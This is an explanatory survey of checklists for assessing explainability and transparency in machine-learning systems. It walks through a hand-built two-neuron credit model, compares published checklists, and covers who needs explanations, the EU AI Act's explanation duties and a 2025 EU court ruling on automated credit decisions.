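# Checklists for assessing transparency in machine-learning systems

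## What a transparency checklist is for, and an example model

A transparency checklist is a fixed list of questions for finding out what people can know about how developers built a machine-learning system and how it reaches its outputs. Developers answer the questions about their own systems, and an assessor, who may be an internal validator, an auditor or a regulator, judges the answers. An affected person is someone the system helps to make a decision about, such as a loan applicant or a patient. Affected people have the most at stake, but they usually neither answer the questions nor judge the answers.

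Some checklist questions are about record-keeping, such as where the data came from, but the harder ones are about explanations. In this field, an explanation is information that answers a stated question about why a model gives its outputs. The question needs to be stated because an answer to one question about a model can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

### Why a model needs explaining

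A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a training procedure works out the rules from past examples and stores them as numbers. A lender might train a model on its old loans. For each loan, it has the known result (repaid or not) and some features, which are the model's input variables, such as debt or a missed payment. Training adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match the known results as closely as possible. Nobody at the lender chose those numbers, and the staff may not know what rules they represent. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, says that because of this data-driven way of learning, even AI experts and specialists in the subject often struggle to understand the outputs.

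Neural networks make the problem worse. A neural network consists of small calculating units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes how each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, x), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

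Each of these steps is simple, but there are a great many of them. The same chapter trains a network to recognise handwritten digits, a standard exercise. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs, for a total of 407,050 weights and biases. It gets 97.0% of unseen digits right, but a person could print out all those weights and biases and still not learn why it misread a particular digit. Larger networks need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, says people have no chance of following them.

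An accurate model does not always need to be explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that work without explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have come to trust the system through long use. They argue that the need for explanation comes from what they call incompleteness, which means that people care about something they cannot fully specify as a target for the model. For example, a lender can measure how well a model predicts repayment, but cannot list in advance every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory.

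In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a similar medical case. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data supported this, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more past patients would not have exposed the problem, since their records contain the same pattern, so someone had to examine how the model used asthma in its predictions.

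### What a list of questions adds

A checklist is more useful than asking the developer whether the model is explainable, because "yes" could mean several things. Lipton found that writers on interpretability used the term in different senses: that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, that the training procedure is well understood, or that someone can extract useful information from the model after training. A developer could truthfully claim one of these for a model that has none of the others.

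"Transparent" also has several meanings. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, tabulate seven definitions, which range from telling consumers how a company collects their data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance. As a result, policymakers and practitioners often misunderstand each other. For example, a bank could call itself transparent because it publishes a clear privacy notice, even if it doesn't know why its model rejects applicants.

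A checklist breaks the vague question of whether a system is transparent into narrower questions whose answers someone else can check. It matters how narrow these questions are. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) argue that existing standards are too high-level to guide anyone, and note that the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions on explainability.

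Checklists also serve more than one purpose. Koster and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Insurance Domain*, wanted theirs to test how complete an application's explainability is and to show the result to clients or other companies. These aims can conflict, because a firm that wants to reassure a client has a reason to avoid answers that reveal gaps. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) puts finding gaps first. The stated goal of its checklist is to give system designers an honest assessment that helps them set priorities, whatever the score.

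Van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues (2022), in *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, likewise do not want people to treat their questions as boxes to tick. They offer them as reminders for professionals, reasoning that people doing complex work often fail to apply knowledge they already have. They also suggest using the checkpoints as headings in the system's documentation, so that there is a written record of each choice for an assessor to examine later.

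This all assumes somebody wants to know the answers. Seven interviewees in *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024) said machine-learning practitioners often have no incentive to pursue such questions. One of them, an AI and health researcher, thought checklists contained good critical questions about a design but saw no reward for pursuing them. That seems right, so a checklist's usefulness depends heavily on who reads it once it is completed.

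### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many cases, while a local explanation covers one output for one case, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan application (Doshi-Velez and Kim's example). Doshi-Velez and Kim expect global explanations to suit someone looking for bias, and local ones to suit someone who needs to justify a specific decision. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a template for describing explanation methods, adds a level in between, the cohort, which is a subgroup of the cases (say, applicants under 25). It's easy to give a correct answer at the wrong level, such as telling an applicant with no debt that debt is the most important feature on average, which doesn't help them.

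At either level, the explanation describes the model, and the world may work differently. Sokol and Flach warn that most explanations are not causal and that users need to know this. Lipton notes, for example, that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing how much they spend. An explanation that pointed to the debt ratio would be right about their credit score, but raising their credit limits would not make them better able to repay.

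### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can get an explanation in two ways. They can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability) and gives interpretability as one reason. Or developers can train a more complicated model and apply a separate explanation method afterwards, which is called "post-hoc" explanation.

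Floryn, a Dutch lender to small businesses that took part in van den Berg and colleagues' project, uses post-hoc explanations. Its model predicts whether Floryn's underwriters will accept an application, which lets the company process about 70% of requests instantly. An explanation method then shows sales officers which features counted for or against the applicant, so that they can discuss them on the phone.

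Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not rely on post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. So an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. She also finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features (roughly, a table whose columns make sense to people), so she rejects the usual defence that black boxes are more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

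Van den Berg and colleagues disagree, saying that complex models outperform simple ones in many situations. The disagreement is partly about data, because how much complexity helps depends heavily on the kind of data being modelled. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Her case is strongest for data in tables, the form most credit data take. An assessor of a loan model can therefore reasonably ask why the lender needed a complex one.

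Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies best, though, to explanations that are themselves simplified copies of the model. *Methods Overview* describes other post-hoc methods that change an input and report what the model then outputs. The results are true of the model, even if they leave a great deal out. Winikoff and colleagues set the minimum standard that any method's explanations must correspond to the system's actual reasoning, because an explanation that doesn't can mislead people and may be worse than none.

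### Four kinds of evidence

A developer who must show how a model reaches its outputs can offer four kinds of evidence, each answering a different question.

- A feature ranking orders the features by how much the model relies on them, under a stated measure, and answers the question "Which inputs matter most to this model?"
- Input highlighting answers "Which parts of this input lay behind this output?" by giving each pixel or word a number for its share in the output (an attribution) and drawing those numbers on the input itself, as a heatmap or as marked words.
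- "Which internal parts of the network do its outputs depend on?" is a question about neuron importance, a measure of how much an internal unit contributes to the outputs.
- A task-level evaluation compares people who have the explanation with people who don't, and answers "Does the explanation help anyone do a stated task better?"

Good evidence of one kind does not make up for missing evidence of another. For example, a developer may have an excellent feature ranking but not know whether it helps loan officers make better decisions.

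### An invented credit model

Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with a huge number of inputs. The following made-up network is compact enough to check by hand. No lender uses it, and its weights did not come from training but were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The model has three features, and each takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

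- D: the applicant has high debt
- M: the applicant has missed a payment
- N: the applicant has a new account

It has two neurons, h1 and h2, and it combines their outputs into a risk score:

h1 = max(0, D + M − 1.5)

h2 = max(0, N)

risk score = 8·h1 + 3·h2

The lender declines every application that scores 3.5 or more and approves the rest. The features are crude versions of real ones. Lipton lists the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of accounts among FICO's inputs.

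The example applicant has high debt, a missed payment and a new account, so D = M = N = 1. For the first neuron, 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so h1 = 0.5. The second neuron outputs N unchanged, so h2 = 1. The risk score is 8 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 + 3 = 7, and the lender declines the application.

With three yes/no features there are only eight possible applicants:

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | New account (N) | h1 | h2 | Risk score | Decision |
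|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | decline |

High debt and a missed payment together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, the sum inside h1 is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the neuron turns into zero. The same happens with a missed payment and no high debt. A new account adds 3 regardless of the other features.

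A new account changes the score of everyone who has one, but it never changes a decision, because 3 falls short of the threshold and an applicant with both high debt and a missed payment is already over it. The new account therefore helps explain why a score is 7, but not why the lender declined the applicant. A single rule, to decline anyone with both high debt and a missed payment, gives the same decision in all eight cases, so Rudin would presumably add that this lender doesn't need a network.

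Trained networks are much harder to explain than this example. *Feedforward Neural Networks* builds a similar network by hand, with three yes/no inputs and two neurons, one of which gives a positive output only when two particular inputs are both true. The chapter then trains a network of the same shape to do the same job, and the resulting weights are numbers like 2.47, −2.74 and 0.0000236. The trained network is accurate to within 1%, but it is hard to explain even at that size, and another training run can produce quite different weights. According to the chapter, easily explained weights do not occur in practice.

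The invented model provides a known right answer. If an explanation method gives a surprising result, the reader can check the formula to see whether the surprise comes from the model or the method. Even so, the formula alone does not show how much debt contributes to the example applicant's score. Debt and the missed payment together add 4 points, and removing either one removes all 4.

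## What published checklists ask

The lender with the invented credit model could fill in any of several published checklists, whose questions differ a lot. Some checklists cover a whole AI system and the organisation that runs it. Others cover a single explanation method, whatever system people apply it to, and a well-known medical checklist covers research papers. An assessor needs to know which kind a developer completed, because an excellent description of an explanation method doesn't show that the lender used the method properly.

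### A checklist for Dutch finance

To make their checklist for the Dutch financial sector, Van den Berg and colleagues first searched the literature in early 2022 for "aspects", meaning considerations or choices that affect whether people get a proper explanation. They took 75 aspects from 32 general papers and 35 from 19 papers on finance. They then held 15 interviews at Floryn and a bank, De Volksbank, with staff ranging from data scientists to senior managers. The interviews covered four uses of AI, such as accepting clients and managing arrears, and yielded 254 quotations, which the researchers sorted into 41 aspects. After a workshop with the companies, they showed the checklist to two focus groups totalling 19 people and revised it.

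The November 2022 version has 18 checkpoints, each with one or more questions. Two checkpoints apply to the organisation as a whole, and the other 16 apply to each use of AI. Most of the questions are about decisions, such as who needs an explanation and how much detail to give them. Three checkpoints cover explanation methods. The team chooses a type of method, such as local feature importance, then a technique, such as SHAP or LIME, and then a software tool. SHAP divides a model's output among its features, and LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one around a single case.

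Only the last checkpoint is about the quality of the explanations. The team must say how it will evaluate them, and the suggested options are three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, so the lender would watch loan officers decide on applications. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in measure, such as the size of a decision tree. The three levels provide very different amounts of evidence, but a lender that chose the least demanding one would still have answered the question.

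Each checkpoint also has a responsible role, which makes the choice, and an accountable role, which approves it. The model developer is responsible for ten of the 18, alone or with a business analyst, including the choice of method, technique and tool. The model validator is responsible only for evaluation. It seems sensible that the person who picks SHAP doesn't also judge whether its explanations work. However, evaluation is also the only checkpoint that van den Berg and colleagues schedule for when the model is already in operation. A lender that followed their table literally could give applicants explanations that no one had evaluated yet, though they advise teams to discuss every checkpoint at the start of a project.

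One of their sources was the Dutch insurance checklist. Koster's bachelor's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the background to that list, which helps explain why some questions are missing. Koster first interviewed four companies in or around the insurance industry. All four used rule-based systems, and two had deployed machine learning to detect fraud. None had deployed deep learning (neural networks with many layers), partly because a claims handler cannot mark a claim as fraudulent based only on a high anomaly score from an opaque system.

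Koster wrote an 11-part checklist that avoids expert terminology and that firms with simple systems can also complete. Koster left out two topics as too theoretical: the level of transparency and the requirements of explainability. The first such requirement listed in the thesis is fidelity, meaning that an explanation preserves the relevant features and structures of the model. The checklist therefore seems to omit the question of whether explanations are faithful to the model, which an assessor would very much want answered.

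### Two lists from data protection

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes 24 statements for an organisation to tick in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. Ten of them are about tools for extracting explanations. Of the lists, this one is the most specific about feature rankings, since the organisation must explain variable importance and interaction effects, both global and local.

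Interaction effects occur when features matter in combination, as high debt and a missed payment do in the credit model. A ranking with one number per feature would hide them. Another statement concerns counterfactual tools, which show what would have to change to get a different result. Removing the missed payment lowers the example applicant's score from 7 to 3, and the lender approves the loan. Removing the new account lowers the score only to 4, and the lender still declines.

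The weakness of the ICO's list is that developers can tick much of it based only on their own opinion. One statement about explanation tools reads "We are confident that they are suitable for our application", and a developer could sincerely tick it without having tested anything. In the longer, stricter guidance under the list, the ICO asks whether the organisation has established, through exploration and testing, that its local explanation tools will inform people rather than mislead them. An assessor who receives only the ticked boxes should ask the developer that question too. The assessor should also question the statement that the tools help staff to exercise better-informed judgement, because developers can tick it without providing evidence about people's decisions.

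One checklist item does discourage overconfidence. To tick it, an organisation must recognise that its tools won't give a complete understanding of an opaque model and must have made this clear to its staff and to affected people.

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) instead has an auditor look for evidence rather than rely on the developer's word. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the document, but the views in it are the author's own. The list is long and mostly about data protection and bias. The auditor checks, for instance, whether the developer has documented the data sources and knows the rates of false positives and false negatives.

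The audit covers explanations in much less detail. The auditor checks whether the developer has documented the "algorithm code explainability" and whether the model is suitably simple and intelligible. If nobody can get access to the code, the auditor also checks whether someone has reverse-engineered the system, partly to detect variables that it over- or underestimates. That could produce something like a feature ranking. But the auditor is not asked to check whether an explanation of the model is correct, so a lender could do well in this audit with a wrong explanation on file.

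### Lists for explanation methods

The Explainability Fact Sheets by Sokol and Flach go much further into that problem. They describe an explanation method in 36 entries, which fall under five dimensions:

- Functional (9 entries): the models and data the method works with, and how much computing it needs.
- Operational (10): how people use it, and what they need to know beforehand.
- Usability (11): how well an explanation serves the person who receives it.
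- Safety (4): what an explanation gives away about the model, and how reliable it is.
- Validation (2): user studies and synthetic experiments.

Several entries call for a measurement. Soundness is how closely an explanation matches the model, and a developer can measure it by comparing their outputs, for example with a rank correlation. Completeness is how well an explanation carries over to other cases, and one measure is the share of cases it applies to. For the credit model, "declined because of high debt and a missed payment" applies to two of the eight possible applicants, or 25%, and is right about both. The safety entries include stability, which a developer can test by running the method several times on the same case.

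Later studies found that LIME's explanations were unstable and less local than people had supposed. Sokol and Flach think a list like theirs could have prevented some of this trouble. That's plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Before those studies, someone filling in a fact sheet for LIME might have written that it was stable. The fact sheet would have helped only if filling it in had led them to test LIME's stability.

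Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, offer something similar for methods of input highlighting. They reviewed 25 papers that introduced such methods and 33 evaluations of them, and arrived at ten attributes. Five are facts about how a method operates:

- determinism: whether it gives the same result every time
- hyperparameter dependence: how much the result depends on settings that the user chooses
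- model agnosticism: whether it works without access to the model's internals
- computational efficiency
- semantic directness: how easily people can grasp what the highlighting represents

The other five require experimental results. Three cover sensitivity, which is whether the highlighting responds properly to changes in the input, the label being examined or the model. The remaining two are minimality, which is low if the method highlights many unnecessary features, and perceptual correspondence, which is whether the parts that stand out visually have high attributions.

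An X-ray example from the paper shows why an entry about settings can be important. Some methods compare the image with a baseline, which is commonly all black. But black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, and a method with a black baseline would mark them as unimportant. The radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed worried that a software vendor might get such a setting wrong.

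They also reject the idea that every method should pass every test. One of their interviewees, a computational biologist, wanted minimal highlighting because colleagues had to read it on long amino acid sequences. Another, who develops highlighting methods, wanted to see every feature that had influenced the output. To judge a method, an assessor therefore needs the developer's reasons for thinking it suits this particular use, as well as the completed card.

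### A list for medical research papers

Medical researchers have several reporting guidelines for AI. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated one of the best known, the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts work towards agreement over successive survey rounds, and 72 people completed both rounds. The 44 items cover what authors should report, from the source of the data to an analysis of the cases the model got wrong.

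Only one item, number 31, is about explanations. Authors who used a method for explainability or interpretability should describe it, and those who didn't can mark the item as not applicable. In the 2020 version, the item gave saliency maps as an example and also covered how authors had validated their methods.

### How the lists compare

The table shows which of the four kinds of evidence each list covers. The last column shows how much a developer has to demonstrate.

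| Checklist | Feature ranking | Input highlighting | Neuron importance | Task-level evaluation | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Berg and colleagues (finance) | As an example | No | No | As an option | A choice of method and a plan to evaluate it |
| ICO (UK data protection) | Yes, global and local | Only in the longer guidance | No | No | That a method exists, plus an untested claim that it helps |
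| Galdon Clavell (auditing) | Not directly | No | No | No | Documentation, and tests of the model |
| Sokol and Flach (explanation methods) | Yes, if the method produces one | Yes, if the method produces it | No | As an option | Tests, with or without people |
| Boggust and colleagues (highlighting methods) | No | Yes | No | No | Test results for five of ten attributes |
| Tejani and colleagues (medical papers) | Under a general item | Under a general item | No | No | A description of any method used; validation too in the 2020 wording |

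None of the six lists has an item about neurons. The closest is Galdon Clavell's question on whether the testing plan includes "white-box testing of the network design", which means testing with knowledge of the internal structure. The ICO's longer guidance mentions breaking a neural network down into its layers and parameters, and a fact sheet could describe a method that does so, but neither requires it. The lists' origins may partly explain this. Koster's interviewees were not using deep learning, and saliency cards are about inputs by definition. In the credit model, the neuron h1 combines debt with missed payments and supplies 4 of the example applicant's 7 points. The lender could complete all six lists without mentioning h1, so an assessor who cares about the model's internals has to add a question about them.

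None of the checklists requires evidence that explanations helped anyone. Those by Van den Berg and colleagues and by Sokol and Flach include studies of people doing real tasks, but both let developers choose an easier alternative.

### Before or after the work

Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of list, following the surgeon Atul Gawande's book on checklists. People using a "read-do" list read each item and then carry it out, while those using a "do-confirm" list do the work first and then confirm that they have left nothing out.

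They class their own list as do-confirm, which is a slightly odd fit because many of their questions are about choices the team has yet to make, and they want people to discuss all of them at the outset. The ICO's list is a clearer example, with statements such as "We have included a visualisation of how the model works". Authors also use CLAIM to confirm finished work, by giving the page and line where they reported each item. Sokol and Flach intend their fact sheet for both uses, and suggest that developers treat it as a "Work Sheet" while they are still building a method.

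Reading the checklist early matters most for tests that involve people. If the lender learns at the start of a project that it should compare loan officers with and without explanations, it can set aside the time and staff. If it learns this at the end, it can only admit that it didn't make the comparison. A lender that buys its model can also use the questions before it signs the contract, and van den Berg and colleagues recommend putting explainability requirements into procurement for this reason.

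### Whether checklists change anything

Critics of checklists usually complain that people tick the boxes and carry on as before. Van den Berg and colleagues reply that they intend their questions as reminders, but that intention doesn't stop a busy team from using the list badly.

A better safeguard is to ask for more than a tick, so that an assessor can follow up the answers. Tejani and colleagues encourage authors to give page and line numbers for every "yes" and an explanation for every "no" or "not applicable". Part of Galdon Clavell's list has one column for a link to each document and another for the reason a document is missing.

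Evidence from radiology suggests the complaint is partly justified. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a systematic review of 118 papers. Only 12 (10%) came with a completed CLAIM checklist, while another 70 (59%) mentioned some kind of adherence without proof. When the reviewers checked the authors' claims item by item, an average of only 81% were valid, even though these authors were writing for publication and anyone could compare the checklist with the paper. A lender's internal documents would be much harder to check.

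Those figures measure whether people fill in checklists honestly and accurately. They don't measure whether the checklist improved the papers, which would require a comparison with similar papers written without one.

The interviews by Boggust and colleagues come a little closer to showing a change in practice. Eight of their nine participants had used highlighting methods before and had generally picked them because they were popular. Using saliency cards, participants ranked the attributes by what their work required and chose a suitable method within minutes. This is encouraging, but the sessions lasted an hour at most, and four of the nine came from the researchers' professional network. Participants may well go back to the popular method at work.

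The evidence for the Dutch lists is mainly that practitioners liked or understood them. Van den Berg and colleagues asked their focus groups why the checklist appealed to them, which was a leading question, and ended the white paper by inviting readers to try the checklist and report back. Koster tested a list more thoroughly. Four companies went through it question by question, said whether each question was clear and relevant, and answered it for one of their own applications. Koster revised the draft after every interview, which probably improved it but meant that no company had tried the final version.

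*Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied ways of evaluating transparency. Checklists were the most common approach, appearing in nine studies, but they rarely produced results that others could reproduce or compare across settings. The 28 studies scored lowest on comparison with other frameworks, at 46.4% of the maximum in the reviewers' quality assessment. Some organisations had adapted the EU's self-assessment list without keeping its full structure or weighting, so two firms that say they used it may have answered different questions.

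Two assessors using the same list on the same system may reach different answers. CLAIM has an item on how much the people who label medical images disagree, but Van den Berg and colleagues, Sokol and Flach, and Galdon Clavell report no such check on the people who fill in their lists. An organisation can easily do a basic check by having two people complete the list separately for one system and comparing their answers. They would probably disagree most on questions with words like "appropriate" or "confident".

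## Deciding who the answer is for

People filling in the same checklist will agree more easily on what a word like "appropriate" means if they know whose question they are answering. The first step is therefore to write down who is asking, what they will use the answer to decide, whether they need a global or a local explanation, and what access they have to the model. The lender with the invented credit model might write that a declined applicant, who is deciding whether to contest the decision, needs a local explanation and has seen only the decision letter.

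This step is easy to skip because official definitions of explainability are already written for an audience, though not always the same one. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), collects several of these definitions. US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles define it as enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The two-neuron formula fully meets the first definition, but most loan applicants would learn nothing from it.

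Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and how much explainability is enough depends on the context and on what the assessor requires.

### Four audiences and their decisions

Developers mostly want to find faults, and they have to decide whether to change the model. A developer of the credit model would want to know that a new account adds 3 points to the score but never changes a decision. If the lender lowered its threshold from 3.5 to 3, it would start declining everyone with a new account, even people with no debt and a perfect payment record. An explanation of one past decision could easily miss this risk.

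Internal validators and regulators decide whether the lender may use the model for a particular purpose, and within what limits. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, global explanations matter more to these reviewers and to developers, while local explanations matter more to individual customers. That is a reasonable default, but a regulator investigating a complaint also needs to know what happened in that case. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to people such as clients, employees or auditors. It wanted to understand what drove the outputs and how the application behaved under different conditions.

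Staff who use the outputs decide in each case whether to follow the model or overrule it. Suppose the example applicant's missed payment turns out to be a clerical error. A loan officer who knows that the decline depended on that payment can see that correcting the record would reverse the decision. A global ranking would show the officer only that missed payments tend to matter.

People affected by a decision have to decide whether to correct a record, contest the decision, or change something and apply again. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may suit lay people better than technical explanations. They give the example of telling an applicant that they would have got their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. The applicant can act on that, but it doesn't help much if they suspect discrimination. They would need to know how the model treats other people, and because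 they can't see those cases, they would have to rely on a regulator, a court or a researcher with wider access.

### Who uses explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people at organisations about how they used explanations. They found that most deployed explanations served machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than the people the models affected.

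Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that explaining a model often involved people in different roles comparing their understanding of it, partly to build trust in each other as well as in the model. So an explanation that an engineer produced for debugging may well reach a manager who has to approve the model, without anyone having checked that it suits the manager's decision.

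Both studies are from 2020 and rely on interviews, so they don't provide a reliable figure for how many explanations reach each audience today. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite more recent evidence from British finance, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods. Half of the respondents only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Knowing which methods firms use doesn't show who reads the results, though.

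Explanations can reach people other than the engineers. At Floryn, for example, sales officers discuss the model's reasons with applicants on the phone. An assessor can check for this by asking the developer to name real users and occasions, such as "the underwriting team, for every declined application", because "stakeholders" is too vague to check.

### What each audience can see

Access limits which questions people can answer. The lowest level is access to outputs only, but some people at this level can see much more than others. A declined applicant sees one decision. Someone who could submit all eight combinations of features would learn that the lender declines exactly those applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment. They would need to see the scores as well to learn that a new account counts at all, and that it adds 3 points.

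An assessor who has all eight scores still can't tell how the model works inside. Suppose the first neuron were max(0, D + M − 1) and the formula multiplied its output by 4 instead of 8. High debt and a missed payment together would still add 4 points, neither alone would add any, and every applicant would get the same score as before. The assessor needs the weights to tell the two networks apart.

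The difference doesn't help an applicant, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to replace the yes/no debt feature with a scale from 0 to 1. For someone with a missed payment, no new account and a debt value of 0.5, the original network gives a score of 0 and the alternative gives 2.

The weights show how the model would score any applicant, but not how many applicants of each kind there are. If very few applicants have a new account, that feature matters little on average, even though it adds 3 points for those who do. A global explanation therefore usually requires data about the people the lender scores. Training data can also help an assessor find problems like the one in the pneumonia model.

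A lender that buys its model may not have much access to it either, and supervisors disagree about what they should require in that case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms not to consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that firms may have to validate such a model using the best information available. The Japanese position is more practical, but it gives vendors less reason to disclose how their models work.

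### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate explanation duties for different audiences. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sorts the duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when it is due.

Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to write technical documentation covering the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. The readers are national authorities and the bodies that assess whether systems comply. Sovrano and colleagues class this as a global explanation that the provider must supply in advance.

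Articles 13 and 14 are mainly for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and for their staff. The provider must give them instructions covering what the system can and can't do, how to interpret its outputs and how people should oversee it. This calls for both global and local explanations.

*Article 86*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is for people affected by decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The deployer must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation is local and comes after the decision.

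Sovrano and colleagues conclude that these readers need different amounts of detail. An explanation under Article 86 should be short and doesn't have to cover the model's whole rationale, while the technical documentation should be detailed. In both cases, the explanation should include the features that influenced the output and no others. This is one research team's interpretation, and courts may disagree, but it suggests that a lender can't send everyone the same document.

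Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14, along with most other obligations for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

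The Omnibus also changed some of what an assessor will see. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A provider must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models or components about the information and technical access it needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The agreement should help a provider that builds a credit system around someone else's model, although this duty is among those postponed.

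If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this test to each type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. A lender that introduced its credit model in November 2027 and did not change the design could avoid these duties for years.

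An assessor should ask when the first copy went into use and what has changed since. It may be hard to say whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. Similarly, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that guidance for banks often doesn't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model.

It's less clear when Article 86 takes effect. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended dates, and the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply to credit until December 2027. Between those dates, a declined applicant could argue that the right already exists, and the lender could reply that no credit model counts as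 high-risk yet. A lender can avoid this dispute if it can already explain its decisions.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a lender to tell applicants why it declined their applications. Its transparency rules cover matters such as AI that interacts directly with people and AI-generated content. The law firm Reed Smith notes that these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### The Court of Justice on automated decisions

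The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives some applicants a right to an explanation, because it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a mobile phone operator that had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that they were not creditworthy enough.

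The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

For the example applicant, "risk score = 8·h1 + 3·h2" would presumably fail this test, even though it is correct. It would be much better to tell them which data the lender used, and that the lender would have approved the loan without the missed payment.

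Companies often say that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The lender must therefore be able to explain its model in detail to an authority, even if the applicant receives only a short version.

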